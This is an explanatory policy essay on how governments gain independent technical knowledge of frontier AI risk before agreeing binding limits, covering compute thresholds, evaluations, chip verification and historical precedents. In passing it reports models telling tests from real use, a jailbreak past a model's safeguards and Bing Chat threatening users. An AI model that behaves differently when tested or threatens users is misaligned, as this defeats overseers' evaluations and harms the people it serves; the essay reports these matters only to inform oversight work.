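# How governments build their own technical understanding of frontier AI risk before agreeing binding limits

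## What a government needs to know before it limits frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models. Governments are debating whether to limit them, for instance by capping the computing power used in training or by barring the release of a model that fails a safety test. A national law or a treaty could set such a limit.

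Anyone who drafts a binding limit has to say what it covers, at what level it applies and how others will check compliance. The companies that the limit would bind hold most of the facts a government needs to make those choices, and to decide whether it needs a limit at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists information that developers often keep to themselves: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the most influential developers "extremely opaque on critical topics".

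### The terms

Definitions of frontier AI vary a little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic opened to selected partners in April 2026, was a clear example. A developer is a company that trains frontier models.

A binding limit is a legal duty, in national law or a treaty, that caps or sets conditions on what a developer or state may do, such as a statute forbidding training runs above a set size. A company's own promise to pause is not a binding limit. Regulators usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during the run. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic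 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, such as a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that human virologists have also answered. A testing threshold attaches legal consequences to the result. For example, a law might bar the release of any model that raises beginners' success at a dangerous task by more than a stated amount. This would be more direct than counting operations. But, as Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, so governments have used computation as a stand-in.

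Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For example, inspectors from a rival state might confirm that the chips in a data centre are powered off.

### Five things to find out

The case for a limit depends on what the models can do, and developers learn this first, often from models that no outsider has seen. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Earlier that week the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The companies had told the US government but were withholding their methods and the exact timeline, so a government without a private briefing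 had only the public statements to go on.

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators cannot reliably tell which models companies use only in-house, or what those models can do, because internal use produces none of the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release. The easiest remedy is disclosure, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report these models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. A government can also run its own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does on some models before release, with developers' permission. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

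Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from helping the wrong person, such as training it to refuse certain requests. The developer knows how it built them, but outsiders may find the weaknesses, and a government can hear about them from an unexpected source. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports, citing a person close to the White House, that Amazon had alerted the government to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of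 users, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. The order reportedly had other motives, including a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But the dispute over Fable 5 was about how serious the jailbreak was, and a government can judge that on its own evidence only if its staff can reproduce the jailbreak and test what it lets the model do.

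*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer knows before a frontier training run starts: the dates, the expected computation in FLOP, the data, the location and owner of the computing cluster, the security measures and the capability it expects to reach. The FLOP figure shows whether the run will cross a threshold, and the dates let government testers plan their work. Officials can also check the figures against one another, because duration, computation, quantity of data and expected capability should be roughly proportional. A mismatch gives officials a reason to ask questions. Companies may resist, since competitors could use the same figures to work out costs and release dates. Belfield therefore proposes sharing the most sensitive details only with companies' home governments.

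Satellite images can show gas turbines beside a data centre or a connection to a nearby power plant without anyone's cooperation, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. A government needs usage reports or inspections to find that out. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor can run this check without seeing the content of the computation.

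It is harder for a government to judge whether it would discover a breach. Developers cannot settle this for it, because the answer depends on chips and people that may be outside any declared facility. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a state would have to track to enforce a cap on training. New advanced chips are manageable because a few factories make virtually all of them. Chips already sold are harder to trace, since smuggled ones may leave no formal records and states may refuse to open military sites that house others. A developer could also spread one large training run over many small clusters, each within the permitted size. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic such a run produces, or that intelligence agencies could look for the run directly. Regular interviews with researchers could also help, as could legal protections for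 whistleblowers, which California has adopted.

Inspectors' work gets harder as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips today, matching it in two years with a run of the same length would take about 1,100 chips at the slow rate and three at the fast rate. A government might well find a cluster of 1,100 chips, but it would have almost no hope of finding one of three. Because the estimates lie so far apart, a government would want to measure the rate of progress before relying on a cap for long.

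A government also needs to estimate what a limit would cost. The largest cost is the value of whatever the limit delays or prevents, and paperwork and inspections add a smaller amount. Belfield expects compliance to take a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop, which is plausible if the largest training runs cost over $1 billion by 2027, as the trend reported by Bengio and colleagues implies. Developers hold the best figures on their own revenue and plans, but they have an obvious interest in a high estimate. A government can require those figures and have its own economists work out the wider effects. Britain is setting up an AI Economics Institute to analyse the technology's economic impact, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). The estimate will also depend on how well verification works. Barnett notes that if rival states cannot trust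 one another's monitoring, they may have to switch chips off altogether, and then they lose the use of existing models as well as new ones.

### Three grades of knowledge

A government can rely on developers to varying degrees for any of these facts. Its knowledge is least independent when it only has a developer's word. It is more independent when the government has checked the developer's claim by reading the underlying records or repeating the test. It is most independent when the government has chosen the question and method itself and done the work with people it employs or commissions.

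Neighbouring governments had very different levels of access to Claude Mythos Preview when it arrived in April 2026. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Those talks gave the German agency some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. AISI, meanwhile, had tested the model and published an assessment.

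Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company gives them, while those at the highest level could rule out significant deception. According to the paper, the best current practice is at level one, and levels three and four are not yet feasible. The paper's auditors are private bodies. A government might have legal powers that they lack, but it would still need the missing technical methods.

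Even at the strongest grade, a government usually depends partly on developers. AISI's early tests require developers to grant access, and a tester must trust or confirm that it is testing the model that customers will get. Governments need skilled staff at every grade to know what to ask for and understand the answer. AISI hired its technical leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

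### One claim at each grade

A developer may tell a government that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Even if the developer is honest, that statement is hard to use on its own, because it might rest on a thorough study or on a short quiz. Developers have often been unable to make that claim. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In such cases, the company is claiming that its safeguards are adequate, and the government needs to examine that claim instead.

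To check the claim, officials would first ask what kind of test supports it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of current practice, describes three kinds. A relative assessment shows that the new model scores below an older one that the developer already considers safe, so the result is only as reliable as that earlier judgement. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think novices lack, and it fails if they picked the wrong one. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of the whole task, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how well the two groups do. Officials would also want to know whether the safeguards were off during the test, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether enough people took part to detect an effect.

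Producing the finding alone requires a trial like the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. These outside researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks (39 four-hour sessions) to work without guidance through tasks that stand in for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

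The trial had too few successes to exclude much, although its result appears to support the developer. Within its margin of error, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than two and a half times the rate without it. This was the largest public trial of its kind, but it still could not give legislators a yes-or-no answer.

Some studies measure skills other than laboratory work. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. A person can write a sound plan and then fail to carry it out in the laboratory, so the AISI result and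 the laboratory trial may both be right. A government setting a testing threshold would have to specify whether it applies to planning or to laboratory performance.

A finding like this also goes out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire listed in November 2026, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If bad advice hindered the novices, a more accurate model could produce a different result, and a government would have to run the trial again to find out.

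Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench a poor rule and waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Views differ on how to respond. One is that governments should build their own expertise before they agree to binding limits. Another is that they should agree to limits first and gather the evidence later. A third is that states sign what suits their interests, whatever their experts know.

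## The case for building understanding before binding limits

People who want governments to build expertise before agreeing binding limits argue from four premises. A badly designed limit does harm and is hard to remove. A government without its own experts has to rely on what developers or rival states tell it. Negotiators have less to argue about once they accept the same facts. Expertise takes years to build, so a government that waits until it needs experts will not have them in time.

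Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, make the fullest version of this argument for AI in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while preparing to write good ones later. They are concerned with "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and they assume there is a real possibility of it within ten years. Their plan is radical mainly because it calls for almost unlimited government spending on preparation, which they think is justified even if a measure has only a 5% chance of helping.

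*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes a milder case. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. The report takes no position on any bill but recommends policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules and outside testing.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

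SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the cutoff would have required another bill. Federal law is even harder to correct, since Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Winter and Bullock also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

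These examples show that limits go out of date, but they are weaker evidence that limits do harm. SB 1047 would have missed a cheap model while covering the expensive ones. Nuclear power is a better example of harm. Winter and Bullock think regulation made reactors uneconomic, and that air pollution from the fuels used instead has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They give no calculation, and the figure depends on how much of the cost of reactors came from regulation.

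The obvious objection is that the effects of having no rule can also be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of the early internet, which engineers designed for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, got into 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The student was convicted, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and they were much harder to fix once the network had become commercial. Winter and Bullock draw the opposite lesson, because they think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has turned out well. Both could be right, since leaving online business alone may have helped it grow, while a few early security standards might have prevented lasting damage.

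Because changing course is difficult, governments risk both locking in bad early rules and missing the chance for good ones. Winter and Bullock choose between these risks using what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They add that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger much if authoritarian states carried on. Someone who expects frontier AI to break the historical pattern would find the case for waiting much weaker.

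### Relying on the companies' word

Tobacco and oil companies show what can go wrong when an industry knows more than its regulators. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the science was uncertain. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63–83%, according to The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The California Report does not accuse AI developers of the same motives. It argues that governments should use developers' expertise and have it independently checked.

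However, a government with the expertise to recognise a false claim may still lack the will to act. Outside researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the US government did not require a warning on cigarette packets until 1966, and after industry lobbying it required only a single line. Tobacco companies also funded organisations that called for more research, a tactic that critics of evidence-based policy often cite.

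Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed that private bodies do much of the work of governing frontier AI. Winter and Bullock like parts of this idea, but they point out that a competent public office would still have to license those bodies and remove the bad ones. Under a treaty, a state that cannot test a model or inspect a data centre also has to accept the findings of a state that can, and that state may be its rival.

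### How experts change what a state wants

Shared facts can affect what states want from a negotiation. Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, that governments often do not know what they want on technical subjects because they cannot tell how a policy would affect them. They turn to specialists for help, and the specialists' account of the problem can change a government's goals as well as its methods.

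Haas called an influential network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas expected members, unlike lobbyists, to withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. In the politics of whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but industry managers and environmental campaigners did not.

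The process often starts with a crisis or a surprising finding. Leaders become unsure what will happen, and sometimes which policy would serve their political interests. Specialists explain the causes and describe who would gain or lose from each option. A government that had seen a chemical only as a valuable export might then start to see it as a threat to its citizens. Some specialists take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, so their influence can last after the crisis has passed. If their colleagues abroad do the same, several governments may enter negotiations with similar ideas about the problem. Haas had earlier used this account to explain pollution control in the Mediterranean.

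Nuclear arms control is another case. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that a community of American experts played a key role in developing the shared international understanding behind it. The community consisted of several factions with some common ground, which suggests that experts can be influential as a group without agreeing on everything.

Haas acknowledged the theory's limits. When experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the issue. Leaders can use expert advice to justify a policy of "wait and watch". States have often responded differently to the same evidence, and he said researchers had not explained how experts persuade a state to accept findings that conflict with its view of its own interests. This gap is serious because a treaty most needs to win over reluctant states. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*,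 adds that the theory had developed little since 1992 and that most studies look at a single case. A handful of case studies cannot show how often experts fail, although they can show how experts gained influence.

Shared facts can also end a negotiation. Haas describes talks on international commodity agreements that collapsed after new research indicated that cooperation would bring no joint gains. A supporter of the third premise can accept this, since abandoning a useless agreement is better than signing it. But more knowledge about frontier AI will not necessarily lead to a treaty.

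AI specialists fit Haas's definition only in part. The California report, drawing on the first international review led by Yoshua Bengio, records broad agreement about harms such as scams and biased outputs. Experts disagreed about AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control, with some expecting harm on a societal scale within months and others thinking it was decades away. Binding limits are mostly meant to address the latter risks. Adler's factions offer some hope, because experts who disagree about the distant future might still agree on how to test a model for a particular skill. British and American government testers have already evaluated models together before release, and such work could gradually produce a common view.

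### Starting before the need is obvious

A government needs scarce specialists, secure places to test models and legal powers to obtain information. Winter and Bullock expect that putting these in place will take years. Private employers can pay orders of magnitude more than governments, and US government hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest higher pay, faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also want agencies to start handling sensitive reports now, so that staff have practice before the reports become urgent.

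Some people worry that a capable regulator will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock accept that they cannot rule this out. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they favour measures such as testing and recruitment that give officials little power to coerce anyone. They leave out a broad expansion of emergency powers because a government could abuse such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. Leaving such powers out is a sensible precaution, but it means an agency could discover a serious danger and lack the authority to act on it quickly.

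### Getting the information

Most proposals from advocates of building expertise first are for laws, and some would bind developers immediately. But the duties concern information and do not restrict what a developer may build or release.

Winter and Bullock distinguish between publishing information, which lets academics and journalists examine it, and reporting it confidentially to an agency, which lets companies include trade secrets and security details. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their internal safety tests and how they protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after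 President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would bring back reporting and then add audits to check that companies follow their own safety plans.

The California report puts more weight on publication, because outsiders are often the first to notice harm. It also supports legal protection for outside researchers, since many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that finds safety flaws. Critics call disclosure that changes nothing "transparency washing". To prevent this, the report says governments should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. That would help, although officials could still read a disclosure and do nothing.

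Employees may know things that their company leaves out of its reports. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing those risks. Many other whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, which leaves a large gap because a dangerous release may be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a similar model to everyone without warning would probably have been legal. A US Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even when nobody has broken the law.

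Whistleblowers and companies also need secure ways to share sensitive information. Winter and Bullock want a designated federal office for whistleblowers' disclosures and secure channels between agencies and with close allies. They would also give developers clear guidance that sharing certain safety information with one another does not breach competition law. Officials would find it very hard to set these up during an emergency.

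### Commitments with a trigger

A conditional commitment, often called an if-then commitment, is a rule that takes effect only when a stated event occurs, which for frontier AI would usually be a model showing a particular capability. Legislators would specify the capability, the test for it, who runs the test and the duty that follows. If a model showed the capability, the duty would apply without another vote. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does.

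Developers already set voluntary capability thresholds. In early 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google set a threshold for models that could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, with a warning level below it. The California report records that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level.

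Anthropic's experience shows why the wording of a limit matters. In May 2025 the company added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them. A law that applied only after proof of a capability would not have covered the model, but one that applied unless the developer could rule out the capability would have. The second wording is safer, but it could also cover many harmless models if the tests are poor.

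Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments as one kind of flexible rule, but they do not propose a specific trigger. The idea also brings them closer to their opponents, because a government that passes a conditional law has agreed to a binding limit before it has all the evidence, leaving only the starting date open. The government still needs expertise, because otherwise the developer would decide whether its own model had reached the trigger.

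### When "first" ends

The strongest objection to this view is that preparation can go on forever. Models change every few months, so officials can always say they need another study or a larger team. The US took almost a decade to require seat belts in new cars after Volvo introduced the modern design in 1959, and the California report says AI allows only a fraction of that time. It warns that the opportunity for effective rules may close, but gives no date or finding that should prompt a binding limit.

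Winter and Bullock describe two ways the preparation phase could end. If progress stalls and transformative AI is clearly not coming, most of their measures become redundant. If transformative AI is "imminent" and "dire risks" to public safety are appearing, substantive regulation may be necessary. They do not say how to measure either condition. This is awkward for their argument, since they expect people to underestimate exponential change and respond too late.

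Developers can also favour building government expertise first, and they have an interest in how long that takes. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government first build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", which OpenAI does not define, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a government that underfunded CAISI could lose the chance to see the results before release.

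None of these proposals specifies what evidence would be enough for a binding limit. A legislature could fill that gap, for example by requiring CAISI to show by a fixed date that its staff can repeat a developer's most important safety tests in the time available before a release. If they could not, a temporary limit would take effect. That would give the government a reason to fund its experts and developers a reason to cooperate with them.

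Winter and Bullock make the more practical argument that even people who want a treaty banning frontier development now should support better reporting, testing and recruitment in the meantime. They think such a treaty is a bad idea, and in April 2026 they saw no realistic chance of one soon. Their argument is persuasive unless this work competes with the push for limits, as it would if politicians treated a new testing centre as a reason to delay them.

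## The case for setting limits before the evidence is complete

Supporters of early binding limits doubt that the evidence will arrive in time. Some harms from frontier AI may be irreversible, and proof of the danger might come only with the damage. The companies that could provide earlier proof benefit from delay. Supporters also think that legal duties would produce evidence, and that a government that refuses to legislate without evidence will therefore wait longer for it.

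### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is mainly a problem of timing. The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Evidence about how the models affect society also arrives slowly, and tests before release do not reliably predict those effects. In one medical study, models that had scored well on standard tests gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Officials may learn of such failures only after a model is in wide use, when developers may already have a more capable one.

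The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues think there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, whereas evidence about more capable future models comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. They recommend no particular policy. Supporters of early limits argue that acting too early is the easier mistake to correct, because a government can repeal an unnecessary rule but cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

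*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against relying on a clean safety record. It gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986. Nine safe flights in a row would happen almost 40% of the time even if each flight carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that none is coming.

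That reasoning would apply to any technology somebody feared, so supporters also need a reason to think this danger is real. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These opinions about something nobody has observed show that the worry is common among specialists, but legislators cannot use them to decide where to set a limit.

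### Evidence from companies that gain by delay

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it. Casper and colleagues use this case to argue that the public evidence about AI is biased, since companies choose what to disclose. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who might otherwise supply the missing evidence. A policy that relies on existing evidence will tend to neglect whatever the companies had no reason to study or publish.

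Casper and colleagues also compare calls for "evidence-based AI policy" with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 several members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The wording is similar, but the case against smoking was already strong by 1965, while the evidence for catastrophic harm from AI was still thin in 2024. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from calls for more research, but it does not show that those calls are wrong.

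One of Casper and colleagues' examples is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers. They found that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not list, including a senior post at Meta. However, the article calls for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish substantive rules, which restrict what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a labelling requirement is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

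### Duties that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI whatever the main risk turns out to be. The first is a government institute to study risks and test systems. Developers would have to register frontier models, including those they use only in-house, and describe each model's scale and intended uses. Both the developer and an independent body would assess the risks. Developers would also report their plans for reducing risks, how people use their models after release, their protections against model theft, what computing power they have and where it is, and whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down. They would have to report serious incidents promptly.

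The remaining measures would help outsiders use this information. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, so a company that skipped a common precaution would find it harder to defend itself. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and AI-generated content would carry labels.

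The law can currently discourage companies from recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's internal email about a possible defect may help the other side in a lawsuit. A reporting duty changes that incentive by making it illegal for a company to leave the danger out of its records. A company could still write vague reports, so the proposal depends on regulators and courts reading them closely.

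By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only the government institute. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have since begun introducing more such measures.

Companies may object to the burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. Casper and colleagues also address the objection that reporting will lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

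Most of this programme is compatible with building expertise first, and Winter and Bullock want several of the same duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* therefore strongly supports early reporting duties but only weakly supports an early cap on training.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

The US acid rain programme of the 1980s shows what can happen when a government pays for research without deciding how it will use the results. Acid rain forms when sulphur and nitrogen pollution, much of it from coal-fired power plants, turns to acid in the atmosphere. In 1980 Congress set up the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the programme was meant to help resolve the scientific uncertainties and determine whether and how to control acid rain. More than 3,000 scientists took part. *A View of NAPAP from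 North of the Border* (Schindler, 1992) puts the cost at $570 million.

One group within the programme was responsible for comparing policy options, with assessments due in 1985, 1987 and 1989. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how a new director shifted the programme towards natural science and disbanded the group. The first assessment came out two years late, and the second and third never appeared. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) blamed managers for underestimating the time and staff that review would take, and found that the programme had cut back its work on economic effects.

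The summary of the 1987 assessment by NAPAP, the US acid rain research programme, called the problem small and exaggerated. Schindler, a Canadian ecologist and critic of the programme, objected to how it measured damage. It counted a lake as damaged only if its pH was below 5, although studies had already found harm below pH 6, which is ten times less acidic. In his team's experiment, a lake lost about a third of its species as its pH fell from 6.5 to 5.05, yet NAPAP would have classed it as undamaged. The programme's director resigned, and a representative later retracted the summary before Congress. According to Schindler, officials had used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both generous research budgets and the lack of new sulphur controls.

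NAPAP's final report, which ran to more than 6,000 pages, was much better. It accepted that damage begins below pH 6 and attributed 75% of acidic streams and 47% of acidic lakes in the eastern United States to acid rain, which had also wiped out many fish populations. Opponents of regulation could use the findings too. As Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported, only 4% of the lakes NAPAP sampled were acidic, and the program found no evidence of harm to crops.

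Congress passed the key bills before NAPAP could issue its final reports, according to Levin (1992) in *Orchestrating Environmental Research and Assessment*. The bills aimed to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning plants by about half, or 10 million tons a year, at a cost that Kulp, the director who had resigned, put in the tens of billions of dollars. Levin, who was on the board that reviewed the programme, blames the timing on missed deadlines and impatient legislators. Pielke and Betsill add a political reason, quoting a former head of the US ocean and atmosphere agency who said the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish because the findings did not support every part of its plan. NAPAP was a government programme, so public control of research does not guarantee that legislators will get the results on time.

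A congressional aide called the last assessment "totally irrelevant" to the 1990 law. Pielke and Betsill think that goes too far, but they agree the programme did not reliably produce information legislators could use. Janetos, who managed research at the Environmental Protection Agency, explains part of the reason in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*. Janetos recalls that most of the money went into studying how acid forms and travels in the atmosphere, while policymakers mainly wanted to know how far the damage to lakes and forests extended and whether it would get worse. Ecological fieldwork takes longer, and it had started too late.

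NAPAP also has its defenders. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the 1990 law as part of the programme's legacy and as a model of cooperation between science and government. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) credits the programme with lasting improvements in quality control and peer review, and notes that its survey of lakes and streams became the baseline for measuring whether the law worked. Even Schindler praises a study of fossils in lake sediments, which established that many lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains had turned acid during the 20th century. Janetos answers "both yes and no" when asked whether the science mattered.

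According to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, the law far exceeded its goals for cutting emissions and cost a fraction of what experts had predicted. But it did much less about nitrogen, although ecologists already knew nitrogen was part of the problem. NAPAP (2011) told Congress that the cuts in power-plant emissions were too small for sensitive regions to recover fully.

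Supporters of early limits can fairly cite Congress's action on acid rain as a case where acting on incomplete evidence worked. But by the mid-1980s, Janetos writes, there was already fairly strong agreement that acid rain had acidified lakes in many places, and little dispute that the sulphur came from coal-fired plants. Legislators lacked details about the extent of the damage and the value of preventing it. Specialists still disagree about whether the most extreme AI risks exist at all, so the precedent applies better to AI risks with a known cause, such as AI-assisted hacking.

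### A trigger written in advance

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The theory was still uncertain in 1977, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate any substance whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

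Pielke and Betsill argue that this sentence made the difference. In 1980 the EPA acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and proposed to freeze production. The Reagan administration then did not act on the proposal, and some members of Congress tried and failed to remove the trigger from the law. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA for not acting on its finding. To withdraw the finding, the agency would have needed evidence that CFCs were harmless, and it had none. It settled in 1985 and agreed to resume work on regulation and support international talks.

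Continuing uncertainty made regulation harder to drop under the ozone law, whereas it had helped officials delay regulation in the acid rain debate. Pielke and Betsill admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the trigger. It also helped that only a few large companies made CFCs and that they developed substitutes. Frontier AI likewise has few producers, but a developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. A similar AI law would need to let someone outside the government sue, since the EPA did little about CFCs for four years until it was sued.

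### A low cap that can be raised

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that goes much further than a trigger. The institute believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

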